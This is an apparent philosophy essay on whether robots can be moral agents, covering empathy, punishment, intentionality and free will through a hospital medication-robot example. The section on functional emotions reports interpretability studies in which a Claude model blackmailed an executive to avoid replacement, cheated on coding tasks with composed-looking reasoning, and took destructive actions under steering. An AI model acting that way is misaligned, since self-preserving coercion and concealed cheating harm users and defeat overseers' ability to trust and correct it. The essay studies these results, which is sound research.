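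Kennett and Aaltola therefore disagree partly about what autistic people are like. If autistic people do share other people's feelings, Kennett's example shows at most that moral agency doesn't require cognitive empathy. Both descriptions generalise about large groups whose members differ a lot.

Semler points out that even if Aaltola's description is accurate, psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents. They might understand moral concepts and choose to ignore them, or have too little motivation to act on them. If so, they are moral agents with little affective empathy, a combination Aaltola thinks is impossible. Or they may fail to be moral agents because of their trouble governing their behaviour rationally, rather than their low empathy, since someone who cannot act on reasons in general will not act on moral ones.

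Human cases cannot settle whether a robot needs feelings to be a moral agent, because every known person, including psychopaths and autistic people, has some feelings. People may also need affective empathy as children to learn to care about others, while a machine might acquire its goals another way.

Semler argues more directly that feelings are not the only possible motive. If they were, people would do everything for the sake of their own pleasure, a view called hedonistic psychological egoism that most philosophers reject. This argument overlooks that a feeling can move someone to act even when pleasure is not her aim. A woman who visits a sick friend may be aiming at his comfort, but without any affection for him she might not visit. Semler's better argument is that, on a functional account of desire, a non-conscious agent could want other people to be well off, and this desire could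 move it to help them. Véliz, who holds that nothing can matter to a being without sentience, would deny that the agent cares about these people, but she would have to accept that it helps them.

Researchers have since produced something like the psychopathic pattern in a language model. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) identified internal features of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that were more active when it answered as a manipulative character than as a kind one. They then strengthened three of these features. On an empathy questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the model's callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its cognitive empathy fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. In short scenarios, it also became more exploitative but no more deceptive.

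These were questionnaire answers, averaged over five runs. Telling the model to play a Machiavellian character produced an even colder profile, with the maximum score for callousness and slightly higher cognitive empathy than normal. The experiment still helps in interpreting the human cases, because it shows that a system's answers can become callous while it keeps most of its understanding of other people. Researchers could detect the change without knowing whether the model had felt any sympathy beforehand.

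### Empathy in action and soldiers without fear

In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) requires artificial moral agents to have empathy, as well as a body, the ability to learn and an orientation towards the good. She describes empathy mainly by what it lets a robot do. The robot must recognise that others have thoughts and needs of their own, give those needs moral weight, and detect distress from signs such as body language and tone of voice. It must also tell a toddler from a magazine rack when it rushes to provide aid. DeBaets does not require human-like consciousness, so her "empathy in action" is closer to cognitive empathy plus a disposition to help than to sharing anyone's pain.

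*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) defines the same phrase in a way that researchers can test. A model shows empathy in action if it is willing to abandon its assigned task to meet a need it notices. The researchers tried to increase or reduce this willingness by changing the models' internal activity. They succeeded in 65.3 per cent of cases with one small model and 61.7 per cent with another. A third model, which had no safety training, became more empathetic in 94.4 per cent of cases but broke down when they tried to make it less empathetic.

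The roboticist Ronald Arkin, by contrast, sees an advantage in machines that lack certain emotions. He argues that fear and hysteria in combat push soldiers towards criminal behaviour, and that autonomous weapons need not have either. A robot would not take revenge on civilians for the death of a friend. Arkin therefore believes that robots could follow the laws of war more reliably than people do.

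DeBaets and Arkin can both be right. Arkin's claim is about conduct. DeBaets grants that rule-following robots might prevent common atrocities, but doubts that they would be moral agents in the full sense. The two also have different emotions in mind, so an engineer could try to build a medication robot that gives great weight to a patient's distress and never panics when six orders arrive at once.

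### Punishing a machine that cannot suffer

Finally, feelings make blame and punishment meaningful. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an autonomous weapon could not be responsible for a war crime it committed. He reasoned that holding something responsible requires that we could punish it, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. A court could order the weapon destroyed, but this would not punish it any more than scrapping it for parts would.

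Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, replies that a limited kind of responsibility requires only the capacity to conform reliably to moral norms. When people hold one another responsible, Gogoshin argues, they can't see each other's motives, and they seldom ask about them when someone behaves well. A man who helps his neighbour to impress onlookers gets the same thanks as one who helps out of kindness.

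Gogoshin then argues that blame works mainly by conditioning. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment stings, and the man may keep his next promise to avoid it. But breaking the promise would have been just as wrong if the friend had never found out. Blame therefore trains people to behave well without necessarily making them more responsive to moral reasons. This training works only if people are sensitive to disapproval, but a robot programmed to follow the norms does not need that sensitivity.

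This goes further than Floridi, who calls artificial agents accountable but not responsible. Gogoshin reserves a higher level, moral autonomy, for agents who act for moral reasons, and does not expect robots to reach it.

Sparrow's premise that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment has not been refuted. Gogoshin responds to it with Angela Smith's distinction between being blameworthy and being someone whom it is appropriate to blame actively. For example, a stranger's cruelty to his brother may be blameworthy even if it is not your place to blame him. But the brother could appropriately blame him. If nobody could ever appropriately blame a robot, it is hard to see what calling it blameworthy adds.

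Gogoshin also says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible. On this account, a career fraudster would not be responsible for his frauds, while a robot that never made a mistake would be responsible for its deliveries. Most people would want the opposite result from a theory of responsibility.

Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilty or be forgiven, and that blaming them would leave what the paper calls a "blame vacuum". A patient harmed by the medication robot might want it to be sorry, and nothing it did would satisfy her. Gogoshin proposes that in such cases institutions should compensate the victim and correct the wrongdoer, as they arguably should when people cannot answer for themselves. A hospital could do both without deciding that the robot was responsible.

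### The appearance of emotion

Coeckelbergh (2009) argues in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* that people blame one another based on how others appear to them, because they never have access to anyone's real mental states. Even a court can only reconstruct what the accused seems to have thought. If a robot one day appeared to have the capacities of a moral agent, people would be justified in treating it as a "virtual" moral agent and holding it virtually responsible. Virtual punishment would require only that the robot appear to suffer. He has since applied the idea to emotions. He argues that robots that merely followed rules would be dangerously like psychopaths, but that robots might learn to produce the appearance of emotion, on which human morality also relies.

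Coeckelbergh does not recommend punishing robots. He thinks virtual punishment might satisfy a desire for revenge without hurting anyone, but would probably make society less humane. He also thinks that no robot of the time looked enough like a moral agent to qualify.

The objection to programmed apologies applies here too. Engineers can quickly give the medication robot a lowered gaze and a trembling voice without changing how it checks a dose. *Robots and AI are not one moral category* (Küçükuncular, 2026) notes that a robot's gaze, closeness and touch lead people to treat it as if it were conscious, and cites warnings against mistaking what people project onto a robot for real moral status.

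Appearances can also mislead when an emotion-like process affects what a system does but doesn't show in what it says. Recent experiments on language models have found apparent cases of this.

### Functional emotions in language models

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters experiencing that emotion, and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion.

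The vectors respond to meaning, not just emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose in the message rose to dangerous levels, although the rest of the wording stayed the same.

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activity or subtracting them from it, a technique called steering. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers strongly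 suppressed "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they strongly increased it.

In one of these tasks, the researchers made the model more "desperate", and it cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed. Anyone who judged its emotions by appearances, as Coeckelbergh recommends, would have missed what was influencing it.

The results partly support Arkin's view. Desperation made the model behave worse, as fear supposedly does to soldiers, but so did reducing the "nervous" vector, which made the model blackmail more often and express few moral reservations. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out a similar result for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative ones reduced them. A machine without anything like fear might be less likely to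 panic, but also less likely to stop and think.

Peiris offers another explanation for all these findings. The model may represent situations, such as having few options left, and the emotion vectors may pick these up only because people describe such situations in emotional language. She observes that a vector for paranoia, an emotional state, and one for perfectionism, a personality trait, both made the model more careful. She proposes deciding between the explanations by checking whether the emotion vectors are active in episodes where the model concealed what it had done. If they are inactive while other features linked to concealment are active, the emotion vectors don't capture something important about why the model misbehaves.

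The two explanations may be closer than Peiris suggests, because on some theories human fear is partly a way of representing a situation as dangerous. But her proposal still matters for measures that use emotion vectors, since a robot could score as "calm" while planning to hide an error.

Other models have a similar internal structure. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the first part of the study on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found that its emotion vectors were also arranged from unpleasant to pleasant, in fair agreement with human ratings. The arrangement from low to high arousal was less stable, and Hollowell did not count it as replicated. Hollowell did not test effects on behaviour. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Sun and colleagues found that steering arousal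 changed how often smaller models refused requests and how much they flattered users. They suspect that this works partly by making particular words more or less likely, which would be a much shallower process than an emotion.

The size of the effect also depends on how strongly researchers steer the model. *Social Priors* (2026) steered versions of another model, Qwen3-32B, as they chose how much money to entrust to others. Shifts of up to four times the natural difference between the model's prosocial and antisocial versions changed the transfers by at most $0.13, though stronger steering had more effect. Steering can therefore show that a representation can influence behaviour without showing that it normally has much influence.

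Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and say that these do not imply subjective experience. They also list differences from human emotions. The model has no racing heart or stress hormones, and it uses the same vectors for its own role, for the user and for characters in a story. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad even while saying something cheerful. These differences don't prove that the model feels nothing, but the steering results would look the same whether or not it felt anything.

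### Testing the three jobs

Motivation is the easiest of the three jobs to test without asking about experience. A tester can give the medication robot a reason to ignore a patient's distress, such as a delivery deadline, and see whether it stops to help. An engineer can then weaken the process that represents the distress and check whether the robot stops less often. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found that empathy in language models has separate components. The tests should therefore cover several kinds of response, because a single score could hide a serious weakness in one component. If the robot passes, a functional form of concern for patients guides what it does.

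A measure can also test most uses of moral concepts, including whether the robot correctly applies "wrong" to unfamiliar cases and recognizes when guilt or anger would be warranted. It cannot rule out Rodogno's view that an agent without emotions would still lack part of the concept, but the missing part would have to make no difference to any of the robot's answers.

The hospital can test whether the robot corrects its errors after a complaint, reports them honestly and helps to repair the damage, but it can't use these tests to find out whether the robot is sorry or whether switching it off for a week would punish it. Remorse and the capacity to be punished don't matter for responsibility on Gogoshin's account, but they do on Sparrow's. A hospital that leaves feelings out of its measure should therefore report only that the robot responds to correction, not that it deserves blame.

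## Whether moral agency requires intentionality

A medication robot fails to deliver a patient's evening antibiotic, so her infection goes untreated overnight. The robot might have caught a wheel on a door sill and tipped the tray. It might have withheld the drug because a clerk had entered another patient's penicillin allergy in her chart. Or it might have skipped her because her room is the furthest from the pharmacy and a late delivery would have spoilt its punctuality record. A researcher who records only harm would record one missed dose in each case.

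If a nurse did these things, people would call tipping the tray an accident and relying on the chart a reasonable mistake, but they would think it wrong to skip the patient to protect a punctuality record. These judgements depend on what the nurse believed and wanted. Beliefs and desires are intentional states because they are about something, in this case the drug, the patient and the delivery. Intentionality is therefore harder to leave out of a measure than consciousness or feelings. A researcher can say what a robot did, and for what reason, without knowing whether it felt anything. But if the robot has no intentional states, it has no reasons, and its skipping a patient is not an action, just as tipping a tray by accident is not.

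Some of the difference shows up in behaviour. Suppose the researcher replays the evening several times and changes one thing each time:

| Change | Tray tipped on the sill | Drug held because of the chart | Patient skipped for punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the door sill | Delivers | Withholds | Withholds |
| Delete the allergy from the chart | Tips the tray | Delivers | Withholds |
| Stop scoring punctuality | Tips the tray | Withholds | Delivers |

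The replays identify the cause of each missed dose, but not every cause is a reason. The door sill causes a missed dose because it is high enough to tip the tray. An allergy warning could come in a field on the chart, a scanned letter or a message from the patient's daughter. If the robot withholds penicillin however the warning arrives, and whatever the brand name, the form of the input cannot explain why, because the warnings have little in common except what they are about. A robot that tipped its tray shows no such pattern, and will carry on to the patient's room if a nurse refills the tray.

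Negligence complicates the contrast between deliberate and accidental harm, because people blame a nurse who runs with a full tray and drops it, even though she didn't mean to. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett counts negligence as a "non-mental" form of *mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty mind. But the nurse is negligent only because she could have noticed the danger and slowed down. A robot that dropped a tray would be negligent in the same way only if it could represent the risk of a spill.

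### Johnson's conditions

On the standard view that Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, defends, people can judge behaviour morally only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the movement.
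4. The movement has an effect in the world.
5. The effect is on a patient, meaning someone whom the action can help or harm.

Behdadi and Munthe reduce the list of conditions for moral agency to four and leave out the intention to act, which Johnson considers critical. In her example, John and Jack both think Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her and see a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not, even though they have the same beliefs and desires, because only John forms the intention to act.

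Johnson thinks computers can meet every condition except the first. When the robot withholds the antibiotic, an internal state causes the delay, which affects a patient. When the tray tips, the robot also fails the third condition, because the sill caused the movement. Under her conditions, withholding is therefore closer to action than dropping is, though she would call neither an action of the robot's.

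She argues that computers fail the first condition because calling their states "mental" stretches the word, and because an intending to act must come from the agent's freedom. She accepts that some computers may be non-deterministic, but says nobody can know whether they are non-deterministic in the way that matters morally. That uncertainty would justify leaving the question open, but she concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own.

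Johnson allows computers a kind of intentionality. Designers make an artefact ready to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and it stays ready after they have gone. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. The designers and soldiers did not intend to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson concludes that designer, artefact and user act together. The mine is not a moral agent but, unlike a falling rock, it is not morally neutral.

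This account works well for the robot that skipped a patient to stay on time, because somebody decided to score punctuality and somebody put the robot on the ward. It is less convincing when a robot learns something that nobody had in mind. Suppose the robot learns from pharmacists' corrections that orders entered around a shift change are often duplicates, and starts to hold them. Johnson says that a computer worm that improves with practice still learns as its programmers made it learn. But the robot's designers supplied only its method of learning, and it learnt about the duplicates from the ward's orders. Similarly, a teacher who trains a pupil to check sources does not supply all the pupil's later beliefs.

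### The Chinese room

The words "penicillin allergy" on a chart are about an allergy only because people use and read them that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A nurse's belief that the patient is allergic seems to have original intentionality, since it is about the allergy whether or not anyone interprets it. In these terms, Johnson's claim is that artefacts have only derived intentionality.

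The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that a program cannot produce original intentionality. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If asked whether the man ate it, a person would say no, although the story doesn't say so. Because the programs could give such answers too, some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

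Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which shapes to hand out in response to which other shapes. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story, background information and questions, and the shapes he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

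Critics suggested putting the computer into a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know this and learns nothing about the world outside. Inside the medication robot, he might match the symbol for "allergic" with the symbol for "hold" without knowing that he was protecting a patient.

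Others replied that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man in it does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a counterexample by the philosopher David Cole, who imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understands English, since none of them does, but they would be wrong. If Cole is right, the fact that Searle doesn't understand Chinese doesn't show that the system he carries out doesn't understand it.

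Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he leaves open whether a different chemistry could also produce intentionality. He denies only that running a program is enough to produce it. He accepts that it would be rational to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learnt that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

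According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle appears to hold that a state with original intentionality must at least potentially be conscious. A researcher who accepted this could not leave consciousness out of a measure of moral agency that required original intentionality.

### Causes, history and learning

Other philosophers think a state can be about something because of its causes, however anyone interprets it. A photograph of Alan Turing is a picture of Turing even if everyone who sees it mistakes him for someone else. On externalist theories, roughly, the robot's internal state is about allergies if it has the right causal connection to allergies in patients. On internalist theories, what the state is about depends instead on its connections to other states in the system, such as those that represent antibiotics, rashes and blocked airways. A robot could have genuine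 intentional states on either kind of theory.

Fred Dretske came to require that beliefs also have the right history. The usual illustration is Swampman, an exact copy of a living person produced by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. On Dretske's account, Swampman has no beliefs because his internal states lack the origin that would make them beliefs. Natural selection or learning can supply that origin. Most machines lack it and so have no beliefs, but a machine that learnt in the right way apparently could have them.

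A view like Dretske's gives learning a role that Floridi and Sanders's criteria leave unexplained. On this view, a medication robot that learnt its limits from pharmacists might have beliefs about overdoses, while one given a fixed list would have none. The first robot would keep any beliefs it had even if the hospital later froze its limits, because freezing them would not change how it had learnt them.

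### The intentional stance

Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality, and holds that all intentionality is derived. People take what he calls the intentional stance when they predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. As *Dennett on Intentional Systems* explains, the 2011 text counts any object as an intentional system if treating it this way helps predict what it does. On this view, a laptop that shows a bouncing icon when the printer runs out of paper wants to print a document and is trying to get its user's attention.

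Philosophers disagree about how literally to take attributions of belief and desire under Dennett's intentional stance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them as instruments for prediction, not descriptions of anything intrinsic to the system. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* emphasises that objective patterns in behaviour correspond to beliefs and desires, so how well the stance works for a given observer is a matter of fact. The second reading is more useful for measurement because it allows for a researcher to be mistaken in attributing a belief to a robot.

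Even this undemanding account distinguishes dropping from withholding. Someone who knew the height of the sill and the speed of the wheels might have predicted that the tray would tip, but nobody could have predicted it from the robot's beliefs and goals. In the withholding case, someone who assumes that the robot believes the patient is allergic and wants to protect her can predict that it will also withhold a related drug it has never handled.

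Searle objects that such views imply that thermostats have beliefs, and that any theory with this result is false. A defender of Dennett can reply that the intentional stance adds little for a thermostat, because a simple rule about temperature predicts its behaviour just as well. A researcher could make the same comparison for the robot over, say, 200 unfamiliar orders. If "it is trying to prevent allergic reactions" correctly predicted 188 decisions and "it holds orders when the allergy field is full" predicted only 131, the intentional description would capture a pattern that the simple rule misses. If both predicted 188, the researcher would not need to mention beliefs.

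### Dropping consciousness but keeping intentionality

Several philosophers think moral agency requires intentional states but not consciousness. Semler notes that the most popular theories define belief by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, none of which has to involve experience. Desire is harder to separate from experience, because on some theories wanting something involves enjoying or looking forward to getting it. Semler replies that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure cannot be the desire, since causes are distinct from their effects. This reply does not address the pleasure of looking forward to something, which comes before the desire is satisfied.

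Gudmunsen uses Thomas Powers's distinction between external and internal intentionality to criticise functionalists who dismiss consciousness and intentionality together. A system has external intentionality if talk of beliefs and desires explains its behaviour well, and internal intentionality if it has inner states that make those explanations work. Data, the android in *Star Trek*, clearly has external intentionality. Gudmunsen reads Danaher and Coeckelbergh as requiring only this kind for moral agency, and argues that functionalists should also require the internal kind.

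One reason is that the argument from observability is weaker here, because on most theories internal intentionality depends on a system's history, structure or physical make-up, all of which investigators can find out about. Gudmunsen also warns functionalists against declaring internal states irrelevant. If scientists established that only biological structures could have beliefs, opponents could say that machines never really respond to moral reasons, and functionalists who had dismissed internal states would have no answer. They would do better to argue now that an intentional state is whatever plays the right functional role.

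Gudmunsen concludes that artificial systems routinely have intentional states, much as companies do on some theories of group agency, but that they are not moral agents because they do not respond well enough to moral reasons. A trade union can respond to the unfairness of protecting only its own members because some of those members see that it is unfair. A robot has no human members, so it needs a moral capacity of its own.

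Whether "routinely" is accurate depends on the theory of intentionality. Gudmunsen concedes that artificial systems probably have no intentional states if a state can get its function only from evolution. Investigators can examine a robot's history and structure, but they will not learn from this which theory is correct.

### Apparent intentions

Sullins sets weaker conditions for moral agency than Gudmunsen does. Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent if it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional and it is in a position of responsibility. It is autonomous if nobody else directly controls it. Its behaviour is intentional if it is so complex that people have to explain it by a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm. The robot is in a position of responsibility if people can make sense of its conduct only by assuming that it has a duty to someone, as a nurse has to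 patients. Sullins says that the robot's beliefs and intentions can be merely apparent, as long as they guide what it does.

A robot nurse that met all three conditions would be a moral agent, although Sullins knew of no machine that could meet them. The medication robot might qualify if it consistently put patients' safety before its delivery schedule, because the natural explanation would be that "it believes it must protect them". The robot that tipped its tray by accident would not qualify on that basis.

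But how a robot appears depends on what the observer knows, as it did with SnackBot and its hidden operator. A nurse may have to explain a robot's conduct by its concern for patients, while an engineer can explain the same conduct by a short list of rules. Sullins requires a reasonable level of abstraction, but an assessor still has to decide whether the nurse's level or the engineer's is the reasonable one.

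An experiment that Sullins discusses shows how easily an observer can supply an action's moral meaning. Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe, which stood for doing good, or to drop it, which stood for doing wrong. Bringsjord used PERI to argue about free will, but the example also applies to intentionality. Whatever PERI's program represented about the globe, dropping it was "wrong" only because the researchers had decided it would stand for wrongdoing. A moral test of the medication robot would have the same flaw if the robot could pass it without representing any harm to the patient.

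Dennett requires more for moral culpability than Sullins does. He requires higher-order intentionality, which includes beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. A robot with some of this capacity might notice that its belief about a patient's allergy came from an old chart, doubt that belief, and ask a nurse to confirm the allergy before withholding the drug.

### Evidence of beliefs and goals

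A researcher can begin by testing how consistently a robot acts. If it withholds penicillin however staff report a patient's allergy, and releases the drug once they correct the record to show no allergy, that is evidence of a stable belief. If it also finds new ways to prevent an allergic reaction when its usual method fails, that is evidence of a goal. These tests would give a measure of moral agency information that a tally of harm leaves out: whether a missed dose was an accident and, if not, what the robot was trying to do.

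Asking the robot is less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words, but then, when asked about Searle's argument, said it did not truly understand meaning. Newer models may give more consistent answers, but training can change what a model says about itself without changing how it handles an order. The robot's explanation is better evidence if it correctly predicts what the robot will do when the stated reason no longer applies.

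Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone can mislead, because luck and circumstances affect the outcome. The best poker player at the table may still lose. They propose looking at how a system processes information. In the simplest systems, the output *R* at time *t* is a scaled copy of the input *I* plus random noise, *ε*:

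$$R(t)=\alpha(t)\,I(t)+\varepsilon(t)$$

The scaling factor, *α*, may drift but does not depend on the input. More complex systems change the input in a way that nobody can reverse, using a fixed transformation, *T*:

$$R(t)=\mathcal{T}[I(t)]+\varepsilon(t)$$

In Kagan and colleagues' highest class, a system's own earlier activity changes how it transforms its inputs. They consider this necessary for agency but not sufficient. A robot with a fixed list of safe doses would fail this condition, while one that adjusts its limits after corrections could meet it. But the condition does not concern what a system's states are about. A hearing aid that adjusts its own filter to a noisy room might meet it without believing anything. The condition could help a measure rule out some robots as agents, but it could not show that any robot withheld a drug for a reason.

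Probing the robot's internal states provides more direct evidence. An engineer might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a patient is allergic to the ordered drug, however the staff describe the allergy. The pattern could still have no effect on the robot's decision, so the engineer should also test what happens when it is changed. If suppressing it makes the robot release the penicillin, and activating it for a patient with no allergy makes the robot withhold the drug, the pattern plays part of the role of a belief. If the decision is instead controlled by a pattern that tracks the delivery schedule, the robot was acting to keep its deliveries on time, whatever reason it gave the nurse.

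Researchers have already intervened on language models in this way. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* provides some evidence of states about other states, which Dennett's higher bar requires, though a model could track its own beliefs without having desires about its desires. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors may also be relevant. If Peiris is right that these vectors represent situations, they are better evidence of something like beliefs than of emotions.

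Someone who insists on original intentionality could accept all these results and still deny that the systems believe anything. Searle would say that the man in the Chinese room also answers consistently, and that a pattern is about allergies only because engineers interpret it that way. An engineer could reply that suppressing the pattern releases the drug whatever anyone calls it. Searle would grant this, but he also denied that water pipes reproducing the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons would understand Chinese. A follower of Dretske would ask how the robot acquired the pattern, and might accept it as a belief if the robot learnt it from real cases.

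Researchers can therefore use a measure to report that a robot withheld a dose because of a state that functions as a belief about an allergy. Gudmunsen would count that state as a real belief. Searle would say that only the people who built and used the robot had beliefs about the allergy, and that the robot itself had no reason to withhold the dose.

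## Whether moral agency requires free will

Suppose the medication robot really does withhold penicillin because it believes the patient is allergic. A critic can still say that it had no choice, because its program settled what it would do with that belief. Spelled out, the critic's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A robot does only what its program and inputs determine.
2. A moral agent must be able to do otherwise.
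3. Robots are therefore not moral agents.

The first premise is nearly true for many robots, if "inputs" includes everything the robot has stored from earlier orders. An engineer could copy the robot's memory just before an order, restore the copy a hundred times and enter the same order each time. A deterministic robot would withhold the drug every time. Most of the dispute is about the second premise and what "able to do otherwise" means.

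### Determinism and chance

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If it is true, a pharmacist who withheld a drug this morning could not have released it, given the exact state of her brain and surroundings. The second premise would then exclude her as well as the robot, and a measure based on that premise would give everyone a score of zero. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky accepts a similar result, though on partly different grounds. He holds that people have "no shred of agency", a claim that *Undetermined* (2025) disputes.

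Physics may not be deterministic. Libertarians about free will think that people are free because the past does not settle all their choices. One of them, Robert Kane, looks to quantum physics for the indeterminism this requires.

Chance alone does not give anyone control. Suppose engineers connect a robot to a detector beside a radioactive source, so that a click at the wrong moment makes it release a drug it would otherwise have withheld. The robot could now do otherwise in the strictest sense, but it would be more dangerous without having any more control. Libertarians about free will therefore require the indeterminism to occur at the right point in the agent's own deliberation. They must then explain why the result is a choice rather than luck, which is as hard for people as for robots.

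### Responsiveness to reasons

Compatibilists hold that people can be free even if determinism is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about why. Some argue that agents in a deterministic world can do otherwise in the sense that matters, while others say that free will or responsibility does not require this ability.

Harry Frankfurt gave the second group its best-known kind of example. In one version, a surgeon has secretly put a chip in a pharmacist's brain that will make her withhold a drug if she is about to release it. She notices that the dose is too high and decides for herself to withhold the drug, so the chip does nothing. She could not have done otherwise, but she seems to deserve credit for withholding it.

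John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza conclude that responsibility requires only guidance control. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* explains that the process that produces the action must be the agent's own and must respond to reasons. The pharmacist qualifies because her ordinary deliberation produced the decision, and would have led her to release a safe dose if nothing had interfered with it. The responsiveness need only be moderate, which means that the agent must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern but need not always act on them. If responsibility required always acting on them, a nurse who knew she ought to check a dose but couldn't be bothered would escape responsibility.

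Determinism might even help with this kind of control. People want the link between their reasons and their decisions to be highly reliable, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that deterministic mechanisms could supply that reliability. A pharmacist who occasionally ignored an allergy for no reason would have less control than one who never did. Incompatibilists, who think that determinism rules out free will, can agree that freedom requires responsiveness to reasons, but they deny that such responsiveness is enough.

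To test whether the hospital robot responds to reasons, an engineer can replay the order with a chart that shows no risk and see whether the robot gives the dose. The engineer should also change details that give no reason to act differently, such as the nurse's name, because a robot that reacts to everything is not responding to reasons. The engineer also needs to test several reasons, because a robot might respond perfectly to a patient's weight and not at all to kidney failure. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a process able to act on one good reason can act on any, which is reasonable to assume about a pharmacist but may not be true of a robot.

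This kind of test can't show that an agent has libertarian freedom, which requires that the agent could have acted differently with every physical fact the same. No experimenter can put a pharmacist's brain back exactly as it was. An engineer can do this with a robot, and if the robot then does the same thing every time, it lacks libertarian freedom. If its actions vary, however, further runs wouldn't show whether the variation was a choice or only chance.

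Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, tested the compatibilist version on language models. Porter set the models' "temperature", which controls how random their word choices are, to zero so that the same prompt would always produce the same answer. Porter then gave them moral dilemmas and introduced new details, such as a personal relationship or social pressure. If their decisions had never changed, the hypothesis that they had a functional kind of free will would have failed. Porter reports that the models adjusted their choices in response to new information and to inconsistencies in their own answers.

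This shows that a deterministic system can give different answers when the facts differ. But social pressure is a poor choice for the fact that changes. A nurse does not become freer when she changes her mind and approves a dose because colleagues are pressing her. Porter also requires cognitive dissonance, defined as psychological discomfort, and a corrected answer cannot reveal whether the system feels any.

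### List's three conditions

Some compatibilists keep the ability to do otherwise. The philosopher Christian List is one of them, and List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions that he considers necessary and jointly sufficient for free will:

- **Intentional agency:** the entity pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
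- **Causal control:** its intentional states are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

Martin Luther supposedly told the authorities that he could only stand by his criticism of the Church. Dennett thought Luther chose freely even though he could not have chosen differently. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values.

The second condition seems to exclude any machine that runs on deterministic code. List's answer depends on the level of description. At the lowest level, a robot is a vast number of logic gates, and their exact state, *s*, fixes its next action through some rule, *f*. At the level of agency, a description such as "it believes the risk is moderate and wants to avoid a delay" covers a whole set, *M*, of these exact states. His idea of possibility at the higher level can be written as:

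$$a\ \text{is possible given}\ M \iff f(s)=a\ \text{for some}\ s\in M$$

If some states in *M* lead the robot to release the drug and others lead it to withhold it, both actions are possible given what the robot believes and wants, even though each exact state allows only one.

An incompatibilist will object that the robot is always in one particular state, which already determines what it will do. Players may consider several numbers for a die hidden under a cup, but only one face is up. List would answer that choices exist only at the level of agency, so it is a mistake to look for them among the robot's logic gates, just as he thinks it is a mistake to look for human choices among neurons. A reader who finds this unconvincing for robots therefore needs a reason to accept it for people, or another account of human freedom.

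Causal control is easier to test. When List raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention controls the movement because he would not raise his arm without the intention, and would raise it in similar circumstances with the intention. The exact state of his neurons is a worse explanation, since many other states would also have raised his arm. An engineer who suppressed and activated the medication robot's allergy pattern to test for a belief would therefore also be testing whether the pattern controls the robot's behavior.

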